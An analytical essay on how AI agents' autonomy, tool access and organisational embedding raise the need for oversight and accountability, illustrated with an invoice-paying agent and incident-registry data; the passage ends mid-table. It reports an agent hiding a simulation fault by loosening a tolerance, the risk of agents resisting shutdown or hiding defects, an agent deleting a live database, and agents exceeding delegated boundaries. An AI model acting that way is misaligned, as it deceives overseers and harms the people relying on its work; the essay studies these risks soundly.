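# Autonomy, tool access and organisational embedding of AI agents, and the need for oversight and accountability

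## What do autonomy, tool access, embedding and formal responsibility mean?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. Most current agents have a large language model at their core. With an email tool, for example, an agent can send a message that a language model alone could only draft. Companies and public bodies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Each organisation has to decide who may change or stop the agent, who approves its actions and who answers for its mistakes. A formal responsibility structure is a set of written rules on these points. An agent's autonomy, access to tools and embedding in the organisation might increase the need for such a structure.

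### An agent that pays invoices

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary mid-sized firm whose finance department has an agent called Heath Ledger. It reads incoming invoices, matches each to a purchase order, drafts a short approval memo listing any discrepancies, and places routine invoices in the next payment run. A human manager must sign off before the firm pays. The agent has a job title, a job description and a monthly performance review.

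A riskier variant (a) drafts approval memos, (b) schedules payments without asking and without a manager's sign-off afterwards, (c) can also edit the supplier bank details the firm holds, and (d) serves several departments and has a place on the organisation chart.

Autonomy is how much an agent does between the points at which a person takes part, for example by scheduling something without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can choose how often the agent must stop for its user without changing the model, the tools or the environment. The paper sorts these choices into five levels by the user's role. The user in this scheme may be another AI system, but for questions of responsibility it must be a person. An invoice agent that reports to a second agent therefore gains no human check.

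A capable model does not by itself make an autonomous agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats capability as only one input into the decision about how much autonomy to allow. Data on the two are easy to confuse because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A benchmark score therefore reveals little about how much freedom a company has given its invoice agent. It is much more informative to check whether the agent's settings require a clerk to confirm each payment.

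Whether an agent can edit bank details depends on its tool access. A tool is a function that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. Tool access covers the tools and the permissions and credentials that go with them. It determines the agent's action space, the set of things it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach the files in a user's Google Drive only through a dedicated tool, a browser with login credentials, or a code tool with access tokens. Similarly, the invoice agent cannot use a function for editing supplier records without write access to the supplier file. With that access, one wrong edit to a supplier's bank details can send every later payment for that supplier to the wrong account, even if each invoice and amount is correct.

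The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its action space. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) use "agency" to mean the reach of an agent's tools and data. They argue that an added tool matters only if it widens what the agent can accomplish in its task. A second program for reading invoices would not. They also treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A manager's approval may make a wrong payment less likely, but it does not make the money easier to recover.

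Embedding means how far an organisation's work depends on an agent and how far the organisation gives it a recognised role. *Agentic AI as a System within Systems* (Sekar and Tech, 2026) describes a four-stage process, from peripheral support tool to embedded organisational actor. Recognition is no longer rare, as 23% of the 1,261 human-resources and finance managers whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed said that their organisation lists AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. The sample came from a professional expert network, so the share may not hold for firms in general. Dependence and recognition do not always occur together. Five departments may rely on an invoice agent that appears on no chart, and a firm may give a job title to an agent that hardly anyone uses.

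### Where the properties overlap

Everyday language mixes these properties. Wiles and colleagues define an "AI employee" as an agent with a standardised, institutional role, and their examples of such a role include access to data and authority to act. Here, data access counts as tool access, authority to act without consent counts as autonomy, and embedding covers only the recognised role and the work that depends on the agent. "Permission" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to permission to write to the supplier file, which is tool access, or to do so without asking, which is autonomy.

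With the terms divided like this, each property can change while the others stay fixed:

| Version of the invoice agent | Autonomy | Tool access | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk confirms every payment that the agent schedules | Low | Invoices, memos, payment schedule | One department |
| The firm switches the confirmation off | Higher | Same | Same |
| The firm adds a tool for editing bank details, and the clerk confirms each edit | Same | Wider | Same |
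| Five departments come to rely on the agent, and the firm puts it on the chart | Same | Same | Deeper |

Feng and colleagues give a starker contrast between autonomy and tool access. An agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision, while an agent with many tools has low autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback.

In real firms, the properties will often be correlated. For example, an agent that serves five departments may need access to five sets of purchase orders. Safin and Balta also argue that designers should deliberately give an agent more limited tools when people have less chance to correct it. If designers follow that advice, the most autonomous agents in use will have the most limited tools, and a simple comparison of incident rates would make autonomy look safer than it is.

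### Oversight, accountability and legal liability

Oversight means watching, checking, stopping or correcting an agent before, during or after it acts. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in terms of monitoring and intervention, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

A person's causal position makes a large difference to oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate from a switch. A clerk who must confirm a payment before it goes out is a gate. If payments go out by default unless the clerk cancels them within an hour, the clerk is a switch, and every payment goes through if the clerk is away for that hour. An auditor who reads last month's payments can only change how the agent handles future ones. A treasurer who caps the agent's payments at €5,000 exercises oversight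 ahead of time, provided she later reviews how the cap has worked and revises it.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the standard definition, in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, an auditor or a court. A finance manager who must explain a misdirected payment to the chief financial officer, and whose bonus may suffer, is accountable in this sense. A payment log open to all staff does not provide this accountability, because nobody in particular has to question it. Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes orders and incentives given in advance. The treasurer's cap is a form of control, while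 she is held accountable if she has to explain afterwards why she set it so high.

An AI agent cannot itself be held accountable. Kun (2025) observes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it. Matthew Kropp, a co-author of the study by Wiles and colleagues, told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process". The agent Heath Ledger gets a monthly performance review, but this does not make it accountable, since it has no pay for the firm to dock. Managers may still come to see the agent as responsible, although the firm can hold only people to account, a mismatch that Wiles and colleagues call an "accountability wedge".

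*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) defines legal liability as legal responsibility, including sanctions for misbehaviour, and treats it as one part of accountability. Legal liability can exist without accountability inside the firm, and the reverse is also possible. A court may order the firm to pay again, this time to the real supplier, even if no employee ever explains the mistake. A manager may also lose her job over a payment that broke no law.

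Sometimes a harm falls into a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), moral responsibility usually requires that a person's actions led to the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. Suppose the clerk who confirmed an edit saw the supplier's name but not the account number, and the engineer who connected the tool never saw the invoice. Each contributed to the harm, but neither had both enough knowledge and enough control to be responsible for it.

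### The parts of a formal responsibility structure

For the invoice agent, the structure would begin with a named owner who has the authority to change or stop the agent and the duty to answer for it. The head of accounts payable could fill the role if she can revoke the agent's access to the supplier file the same evening. If she can't, she would be in the kind of arrangement Gaube and colleagues warn about, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Ownership need not make her a scapegoat. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes answerability from blameworthiness, so the responsible person owes an explanation first and faces blame only if the explanation fails.

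An approval step stops the agent until a person consents, for instance before it edits bank details. Separation of duties prevents any person or system from completing a sensitive transaction alone. If the agent changes a supplier's account number, someone else must release the next payment to that supplier. An approval step does not guarantee this, because one inattentive clerk could approve both the edit and the payment. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) expects agents in software teams to let one responsible person or unit command far more work, but it keeps several people involved where a task calls for separation of duties or the law demands it.

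Records of what the agent changed, which credentials it used and who consented let an investigator trace a wrong account number to its source. Escalation duties specify who must be told of a failure and how soon. For example, a clerk who takes a supplier's complaint about a missing payment must tell the owner that day. Safin and Balta use "escalation" differently, for a pause that the agent triggers when its confidence is low or the case lies outside its remit. That pause helps only when the agent detects the problem, whereas a duty on staff also covers failures that the agent missed. The rules must also specify who explains the loss and who compensates for it. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) treats redress as part of accountability, alongside responsibility and auditability.

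Research on organisations, as *Harder Than the Task* (2026) summarises it, treats rules, decision rights, monitoring and other parts of an organisation's structure as responses to different demands, and sometimes as alternatives to one another. An invoice agent with new powers may therefore need a different part of that structure rather than more of every part.

### Need, existence and effect

An organisation needs a structure to the extent that the structure, if it worked as intended, would prevent harm, or harm for which nobody is accountable. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a year and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong account, losing the firm €2,000 each time. The expected loss is €20,000 a year. If an attentive second check would catch eight in ten of these errors, the need for that check amounts to €16,000 a year. If the checker clicks through the queue and catches only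 one in ten, the check still exists, but its effect is €2,000 a year.

The firm's records would not show the difference. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes this point about software teams, whose systems log the same approval whether or not the reviewer understood the change. The paper's argument is structural, and it does not measure how often this happens.

There is no obvious way to put a value on harm that nobody answers for. Even if a named owner prevented none of the ten wrong payments, she could still meet a need if no one else would have to explain them to the supplier or the board.

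The number of rules a firm has written does not measure its need for oversight. Firms may write rules because they are large, because an auditor asked for them or because something has already gone wrong. Wiles and colleagues found agents on organisation charts most often in large firms and in technology and financial services, where written procedures are probably more extensive. A finding that such agents have more rules around them could therefore reflect only the firm's size and sector. Low incident numbers do not show that a firm had little need for oversight either, because its rules may have prevented incidents.

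Legal duties are an equally uncertain guide. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Legislators defined that class by judging kinds of use, before anyone knew how a particular firm would set up a particular agent, so an agent outside the class may still be able to empty a bank account.

### Three claims and what would count against them

The autonomy claim is that, with tools and embedding fixed, the need for oversight and accountability rises as people take part less often. This risks being circular, because an approval step is part of a formal structure and also lowers autonomy by definition. The claim is more than a matter of definition only if it concerns harm. When the firm switches off the clerk's confirmation, more payments should go wrong, or more errors should go unexplained, so that owners, records and separation of duties have more to prevent.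 If wrong payments and unexplained losses stayed level, that would count against the claim. This is quite possible, since the clerk may have caught almost nothing, and human overseers can introduce errors of their own, as Gaube and colleagues note.

The tool claim holds that the need for oversight and accountability rises with tool access when autonomy and embedding stay fixed. Tool access can mean the number of tools an agent has or its action space, the set of actions it can take. If an agent with twenty tools for reading did less harm than an otherwise similar agent with a single tool for making payments, the claim would be wrong about the number of tools but could still be right about the action space. It would be evidence against the action-space version if a firm let its agent edit bank details, kept its approval rules unchanged, and saw no increase in preventable or unanswered harm.

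The embedding claim is that, with autonomy and tools fixed, the need for oversight and accountability rises as more work depends on the agent or as its role gains recognition. An agent that handles invoices for five departments instead of one will make more errors in total, even if it is no more dangerous than before. The claim therefore adds something beyond volume only if the harm per invoice grows, or if nobody is accountable for a larger share of the errors. It would be weakened if errors in a widely used agent were noticed sooner because more people see its work, or if a place on the organisation chart made it clearer who is accountable.

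Each claim might also hold only at certain levels of the other properties. An agent that can only read invoices may run unattended for a year without misdirecting a payment. Autonomy would then add little to the need for payment controls, but it might add a great deal once the same agent can move money. Finding no effect of autonomy among read-only agents would therefore limit the claim about autonomy without refuting it for agents that can make payments.

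## Why would a more powerful agent need more formal responsibility?

A more powerful agent can lose a firm more money and leave more errors that nobody has to explain. These are separate reasons for formal responsibility. For example, better checks might halve the losses from an agent that handles invoices and still leave an unpaid supplier with nobody to complain to.

### Expected losses

A simple formula captures the argument about losses:

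expected loss = actions × error rate × chance that nobody catches the error × harm per error

Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day and gets 2% (four) of them wrong. A clerk catches 90% of the errors, and each one missed costs the firm €500. The expected loss is then 200 × 0.02 × 0.1 × €500 = €200 a day. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the earlier changes. All its figures are invented.

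| Change | Invoices a day | Error rate | Errors missed | Harm per error | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 2% | 10% | €500 | €200 |
| More autonomy: the firm drops most checks | 200 | 2% | 80% | €500 | €1,600 |
| Wider tool access: the agent can edit bank details | 200 | 2% | 80% | €5,000 | €16,000 |
| Deeper embedding: five times as many invoices | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | €5,000 | €80,000 |
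| A more reliable agent | 1,000 | 0.1% | 80% | €5,000 | €4,000 |

Because the factors multiply, each property matters more when the others are high. The tool for editing bank details adds €14,400 a day if people catch only 20% of errors, but would add €1,800 if they still caught 90%.

Greater reliability reduces the loss. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% removes 95% of it, although the remaining €4,000 is still twenty times the original €200. To get back to €200, the agent could make only one error in 20,000 invoices. In principle, then, a reliable enough agent can offset the effect of all three properties on the loss.

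A second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors would save €160 a day at the starting point and €64,000 a day at the peak. If she costs €300 a day, she isn't worth hiring at the starting point but clearly is at the peak.

The formula treats the factors as independent, but one clerk with limited capacity may catch a smaller share of errors as volume grows. It also gives only an average. A loss of €4,000 a day could mean small, steady losses or a single loss of €1.46 million once a year, which might bankrupt a small firm. The fivefold increase in volume leaves the loss per invoice at €80, so the formula alone supports the embedding claim only to the extent that embedding raises volume.

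### Errors that nobody answers for

Large organisations had trouble assigning responsibility long before AI agents existed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

When an agent handles invoices, more people have a part in each payment. A vendor supplies the model, an engineer connects the supplier file, and a manager sets the payment limit. Each new tool brings in the people who built and configured it, and each new department brings in people who rely on the result. Autonomy, however, removes the clerk who would have confirmed the payment and who was the person closest to any error.

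In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that individuals can still be responsible in many such cases, partly because negligent ignorance is no excuse. An executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A finance manager who lets an agent edit bank details therefore can't defend herself by saying she didn't expect it to enter this particular supplier's account number incorrectly.

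Even so, the individuals' faults may add up to much less than the harm. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame. Overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine. The engineer who built the invoice agent probably knows it best, but she would be judging her own work.

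Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for the actions of a learning machine. Normally, the operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, so she controls it and is responsible for it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory.

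Matthias adds that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that figure does not establish who is responsible when one fails. Similarly, an error rate of 0.1% makes the invoice agent's wrong payments rarer, but a supplier who suffers one still needs somebody to answer for it. Reliability can therefore offset the expected loss without closing the responsibility gap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes this gap as a matter of degree: the more complex a technology is and the less people can intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible. This would support the autonomy claim, but Matthias's strongest cases involve machines that learn while they operate, whereas many AI agents run on a model that stays fixed between updates. Hydari and Muzaffar's *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) identifies another source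 of unpredictability, which is that an agent given the same input twice may call different tools in a different order.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI does not have to create such gaps, and that responsibility disappears because of choices people make about the technology and the institution around it. This is plausible, since a firm can decide before deployment who will answer for an agent's errors. If they are right, the case for formal responsibility is even stronger, because a formal structure could close the gap.

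### The right to decide and the power to decide

Assigning responsibility on paper does not give anyone control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a manager and her subordinate choose a project. The manager learns enough to pick the best project herself with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough to propose one with probability e. When she is uninformed, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could be worse. Her expected payoff is

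u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is her gain from the project she would prefer, α is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the project he prefers, and g(E) is the cost of her attention.

Full attention is worth B(1 − eα) more than none, before subtracting its cost. If B is €100, that is €20 when eα is 0.8, but only €2 when eα is 0.98. A manager who approves good proposals without reading them may therefore be acting sensibly. For the invoice agent, the model implies that greater reliability tends to move real authority from the manager to the agent, even though the manager keeps her right to refuse. It also implies that as the agent makes fewer errors, the manager may catch fewer of them, an effect that is missed when only one factor in the loss formula is changed at a time.

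Aghion and Tirole show that real authority also moves to subordinates when a manager has too much to supervise, when decisions are urgent and when several superiors share control. An agent that serves five departments could easily work under all three conditions. Its named owner would need the time and information to supervise it, as well as the title. Otherwise she could become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

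In the model, subordinates also work harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule them, which is a reason to give them formal authority. This reason has no obvious equivalent for software, so a firm that keeps the right to decide with a person loses speed but probably does not make the agent less diligent.

### Discipline without sanctions

A firm can leave many rules unwritten for a human clerk because she has a job and a reputation to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that an AI agent is not restrained in this way. Engineers can retrain the agent, restrict its tools or switch it off after a failure, whereas the prospect of a sanction affects a person before she acts.

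DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, and so hide a fault that matters to the scientists. A human scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she would know that it could damage her career. The agent may well predict that the change will hide the fault, but it has no future of its own to protect.

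Schmitz and Bryson make a related point about public administration, where discipline works only on those who respond to penalties. DeBardeleben warns that building agents to care about penalties could backfire, since an agent that wanted to keep its authority might resist shutdown or hide its defects. He recommends instead that the process proposing an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it, which is close to separation of duties.

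It is unclear how strong this argument is, because DeBardeleben does not measure how many errors or abuses the fear of sanctions prevents among people, and a well-trained agent may follow a rule more consistently than a frightened clerk. Weak and powerful agents are also equally unable to suffer a sanction, so this alone cannot explain why a more powerful agent would need more formal responsibility. DeBardeleben's explanation is that the absence of deterrence matters more as an agent can change more things and as those changes become harder to undo, whereas it hardly matters for an agent that only summarises logs. This supports the claim about tool access, at least where tool access means the action space, more directly than the claims about autonomy and embedding.

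### Uncertainty, interdependence and coupling

Theories of organisation give some guidance on what kind of structure a firm needs. Contingency theory holds that no structure is best everywhere, and that an organisation performs well when its structure fits the uncertainty and interdependence of its work. *Harder Than the Task* describes three forms of interdependence, which the invoice agent can illustrate:

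- **Pooled:** five departments use the agent separately, and their payments meet only in the firm's accounts.
- **Sequential:** the agent's output feeds the treasurer's cash forecast.
- **Reciprocal:** the forecast also determines which invoices the agent pays next, so the agent and the treasurer must keep adjusting to each other.

Each form requires more coordination than the one before. *Harder Than the Task* also explains that firms can rely on rules and hierarchy for predictable work, but need better information systems and more direct contact between units as uncertainty grows.

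The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in technologies such as nuclear power is more pessimistic. It has two dimensions of risk, according to Princeton University Press' page for *Normal Accidents*. Interactions can be linear or complex, and coupling can be loose or tight. When coupling is tight, events in one part of a system easily spread to distant parts. When interactions are also complex, small failures can combine in ways that operators don't foresee and don't have time to stop.

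In 1980, for example, an oil rig drilled into a salt mine under Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, and the lake drained within seven hours. *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopaedia entry on Perrow's book of the same name, reports that the operators of the rig and the mine did not understand how their systems were connected. Afterwards, each blamed the others. Complexity thus caused the accident and also made it hard to determine who was responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands.

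Both theories are older than today's AI agents, so the following predictions are extrapolations:

| Property | Contingency theory | Perrow's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rules are enough for predictable work. Uncertain work needs quick ways to bring in people with more information. | Fewer pauses tighten the coupling, so an error can spread before anyone stops it. |
| Tool access | A new tool matters if it makes the agent and other units depend on each other. | Tools that act on shared records create interactions that nobody planned. |
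| Embedding | The need for coordination grows as departments move from pooled to reciprocal interdependence. | Complexity and coupling both increase, so a single failure reaches further. |

The predictions about embedding supply what the loss formula leaves out. The same error can do more harm because of what depends on it. If the agent records a €10,000 invoice as €100,000 and only one department uses the entry, that department may simply correct it. If the treasurer's forecast also depends on the entry, the firm may take out a loan it doesn't need.

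Neither theory implies that more formal rules are always better. On the contingency view, a firm with highly uncertain work may gain more from a direct line between the agent's owner and the treasurer than from more rules. On Perrow's theory, the worry is that safeguards themselves add complexity. Princeton University Press gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. Similarly, a slow approval queue might lead clerks to pay urgent invoices by hand, and the agent might then pay them again. Delaying payments for 24 hours after any change of bank details could be safer than adding another approval, because it loosens the coupling between the change and the payment.

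PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for health-care readers, gives a strong form of Perrow's conclusion, that in some settings major accidents become more likely over time whatever people do to increase safety. Formal responsibility would then do little to prevent accidents in those settings, though it could still determine who explains them. But *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that complexity and coupling produce accidents only when something also goes wrong, so the error rate still matters.

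### When responsibility cannot move

Firms often buy agents, or the services that agents call, from other companies. Hydari and Muzaffar ask whether responsibility can move to the supplier along with the work. Their answer depends on verification cost and responsibility transferability. The first is the cost of finding out whether an output is correct, complete and defensible. The second is the extent to which contracts, professional rules or working arrangements allow another organisation to take responsibility for the output. If verification cost is low and responsibility can move, a firm can buy the work like any other component. Otherwise, the firm should keep control of the evidence, the review and the sign-off.

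Reading totals from invoices meets both conditions, because a clerk can compare each total with the document and the supplier can guarantee a level of accuracy. By contrast, an outside service may calculate a risk score for a new business partner, but approving the partner affects the firm's contracts and legal compliance, and responsibility for the approval stays with named people or committees inside the firm. Easy verification is not enough by itself, since a lawyer remains responsible for a brief she files in court even if somebody has verified every citation in it.

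In this theory, autonomy matters mainly because it can make verification harder. When an agent chooses its own steps and varies them between runs, a reviewer may have to check the steps as well as the result. But an agent that extracts invoice totals unattended all day could still need less retained accountability than one that recommends new suppliers and pauses after every step. Greater autonomy would therefore require more accountability only for some tasks.

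Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move into prompts and agent workflows that nobody governs. An employee might instruct the invoice agent to approve anything under €500 from a known supplier. That instruction is now company policy, but it has no owner, no version history and no test to show that it works. If five departments each add their own instructions, the firm may have contradictory policies that it doesn't know about. Organisations therefore have good reason to assign formal ownership of an agent's instructions as the agent becomes more embedded in their work, even if the agent makes few errors.

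The theory remains untested. Hydari and Muzaffar derive seven propositions and illustrate them with cases they selected for contrast. They mainly explain which organisation must keep accountability, and say less about how much formal structure it needs internally. Their predictions may change if cheaper verification, certification or insurance makes responsibility easier to transfer.

### The objection that ordinary management is enough

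Managers have always delegated work to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict. For *Agentic AI at Scale* (2025), MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches; 69% agreed and 25% disagreed.

Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG and one of the sceptics, regards an agent as a new type of team member that managers can handle with clear boundaries, appropriate monitoring and attention to outcomes. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai pointed out that society already governs fast and opaque systems such as nuclear power, algorithmic trading and aviation. He argues that governance starts with naming an accountable person rather than with a framework, and suspects that calls for new models help firms avoid doing so.

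The panel's vote records expert opinion about new approaches, not about more formal ones. Shah strongly disagrees with the majority but wants every agent to have an accountable human, which is the core of a formal responsibility structure. His examples, nuclear power and aviation, rely heavily on licences, written procedures and incident reports, so they are evidence that formal responsibility can be necessary without being new.

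A stronger version of the objection is that legal liability already gives firms enough reason to be careful, as it does with autopilots and medical devices. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but replies that liability falls on the organisation, and can affect what the agent does only through controls that exist before it acts. Without them, liability takes effect only after the harm. These controls can be light for a read-only agent, but an agent that can change records and act on them needs preventive limits and evidence for later review.

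Dias's comparison of an agent with a team member is weaker where it relies on the judgement people use without instructions. Jai Ganesh, chief product officer at Harman International, told MIT Sloan Management Review that agents need defined roles, permitted decisions and thresholds for escalation. With human workers, much of this stays implicit and depends on the judgement of both manager and worker. A clerk who notices that a familiar supplier has changed its bank details may phone the supplier, although no rule tells her to. With an agent, the firm must either trust the model to do something similar or write the rule down.

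## Does the need rise with an agent's autonomy?

If the need for oversight and accountability rises with autonomy, agents that people check less often should cause more harm that owners, records and separation of duties could prevent or explain. An ideal test would place the same agent with the same tools in many similar firms, vary only how often it stops for a person to check its work, and count the losses. The evidence discussed here is less direct and comes from incident records, usage data, a survey of developers and older experiments on automation.

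### How to measure autonomy

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the role that the user still has. For the invoice agent, the levels might look like this:

| Level and user's role | What the invoice agent does | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Looks up a purchase order when she asks | Plans the work and makes every decision |
| 2. Collaborator | Matches some invoices while she handles others | Edits the agent's plan or takes over any task |
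| 3. Consultant | Plans the payment run and asks which suppliers are urgent | Gives advice and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Runs the whole process and contacts her only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Consents, refuses or supplies a missing password |
| 5. Observer | Pays every invoice alone | Reads the log and can use an emergency off-switch |

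The scale ranks agents by how involved the user is, which does not always match how risky they are. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone (level 5) with one that needs a user's approval to do so (level 4). If a simple approval is enough, the two carry similar risks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scale and adds that higher levels require more rigorous governance. This restates the claim that the need for oversight rises with autonomy, and a scale cannot show whether that claim is true.

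It is also hard to place an agent on the scale. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The help it needed determines its level. But this test measures the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed, and the firm may require much more.

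Running time is easier to measure, but it is a weak proxy for autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Faster models and parallel sub-agents shorten these times, and harder tasks lengthen them, even if supervision stays the same. An invoice agent that pays 500 suppliers in 20 seconds does far more without a person than one that reads a contract for ten minutes and then asks a clerk what to do.

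The number of steps an agent takes between two points of human involvement is a better measure, because small errors can compound. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 10% after ten steps and 39% after fifty. However, this measure counts reading an invoice and paying it as equal steps, even though their consequences differ.

### Harm in the Agent Incident Registry

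*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) appears to give strong support to the autonomy claim. It compiles 487 records of events publicly disclosed between 2022 and 2026. In 336 of them, a system built on generative AI took the action itself. The registry counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered it. It records realised harm in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for copilots that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

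Each label describes the most independent action in an event. An assistant acts within an exchange that its user started. A semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps within a delegated task, as Replit's coding agent did when it deleted a live database. A fully autonomous system might be a bot that keeps choosing and publishing posts with no person checking them.

Kumar and colleagues deny that the figures show an effect of autonomy, mainly because of how the cases came to light. Some records describe field events, meaning attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. Others describe weaknesses that researchers reported to a vendor or demonstrated themselves, usually without harming anyone. The next table regroups the registry's counts into these two groups.

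| Autonomy in the event | Records | Field events | Realised harm, all records | Realised harm, field events | Realised harm, researchers' reports and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

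The share of records with realised harm closely follows the share that are field events. At every level of autonomy, harm is common among field events and rare among researchers' reports. So the share with realised harm rises from 8% to 54% mostly because researchers supplied nearly all the records on assistants but fewer than half of those on fully autonomous systems.

Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares were then 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so they did not rise steadily with autonomy. They do not offer these as corrected estimates either, since the standard mix comes from the same selective registry.

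The registry also doesn't count deployments. The 54% is a share of the records on fully autonomous systems, so it doesn't measure what share of those systems cause harm. If firms ran 100,000 assistants and 1,000 fully autonomous agents, and 50 of each harmed someone, an autonomous agent would be 100 times as likely as an assistant to do harm. The registry could contain the same records if the deployment numbers were reversed and an assistant were 100 times as likely to do harm.

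Some of the cells are also nearly empty. The approval-gated group has only two field events, so one more harmful case would raise its share from 8% to 12%. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those involved realised harm.

The coding may also introduce a bias that Kumar and colleagues do not discuss. Agents are labelled by what they did in the event, so a copilot that skipped its approval step would probably count as semi-autonomous. The approval-gated group would then lose the cases in which approval failed. Testing the autonomy claim also requires comparing agents with the same tools, which the registry does not allow because tool access is unknown for all 487 records.

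Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda and disclose that it sells agent-security products. This conflict of interest could have affected how they collected and coded cases. Their reading of the autonomy figures runs against that interest, since a clear link between autonomy and harm would help sell such products. The figures are consistent with autonomy having a large effect on harm or none.

### How failures change with autonomy

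Incident records are better suited to showing what kinds of failure occur. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the form of a failure changes as an agent does more alone. The Carnegie Mellon University team started with 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, searched by product name, tag and title words, and removed duplicates. They then checked 950 candidates against their source reports and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent caused an actual failure or harm to people who used or encountered it.

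Two researchers developed 12 failure modes from the incidents and assigned each incident every mode that its sources supported. They also rated the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent led while the user delegated, approved or observed. When both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents, they agreed closely on autonomy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 means complete agreement.

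In the table, percentages are shares of all incidents in the band.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information comes from or whether anyone checked it | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
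| Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
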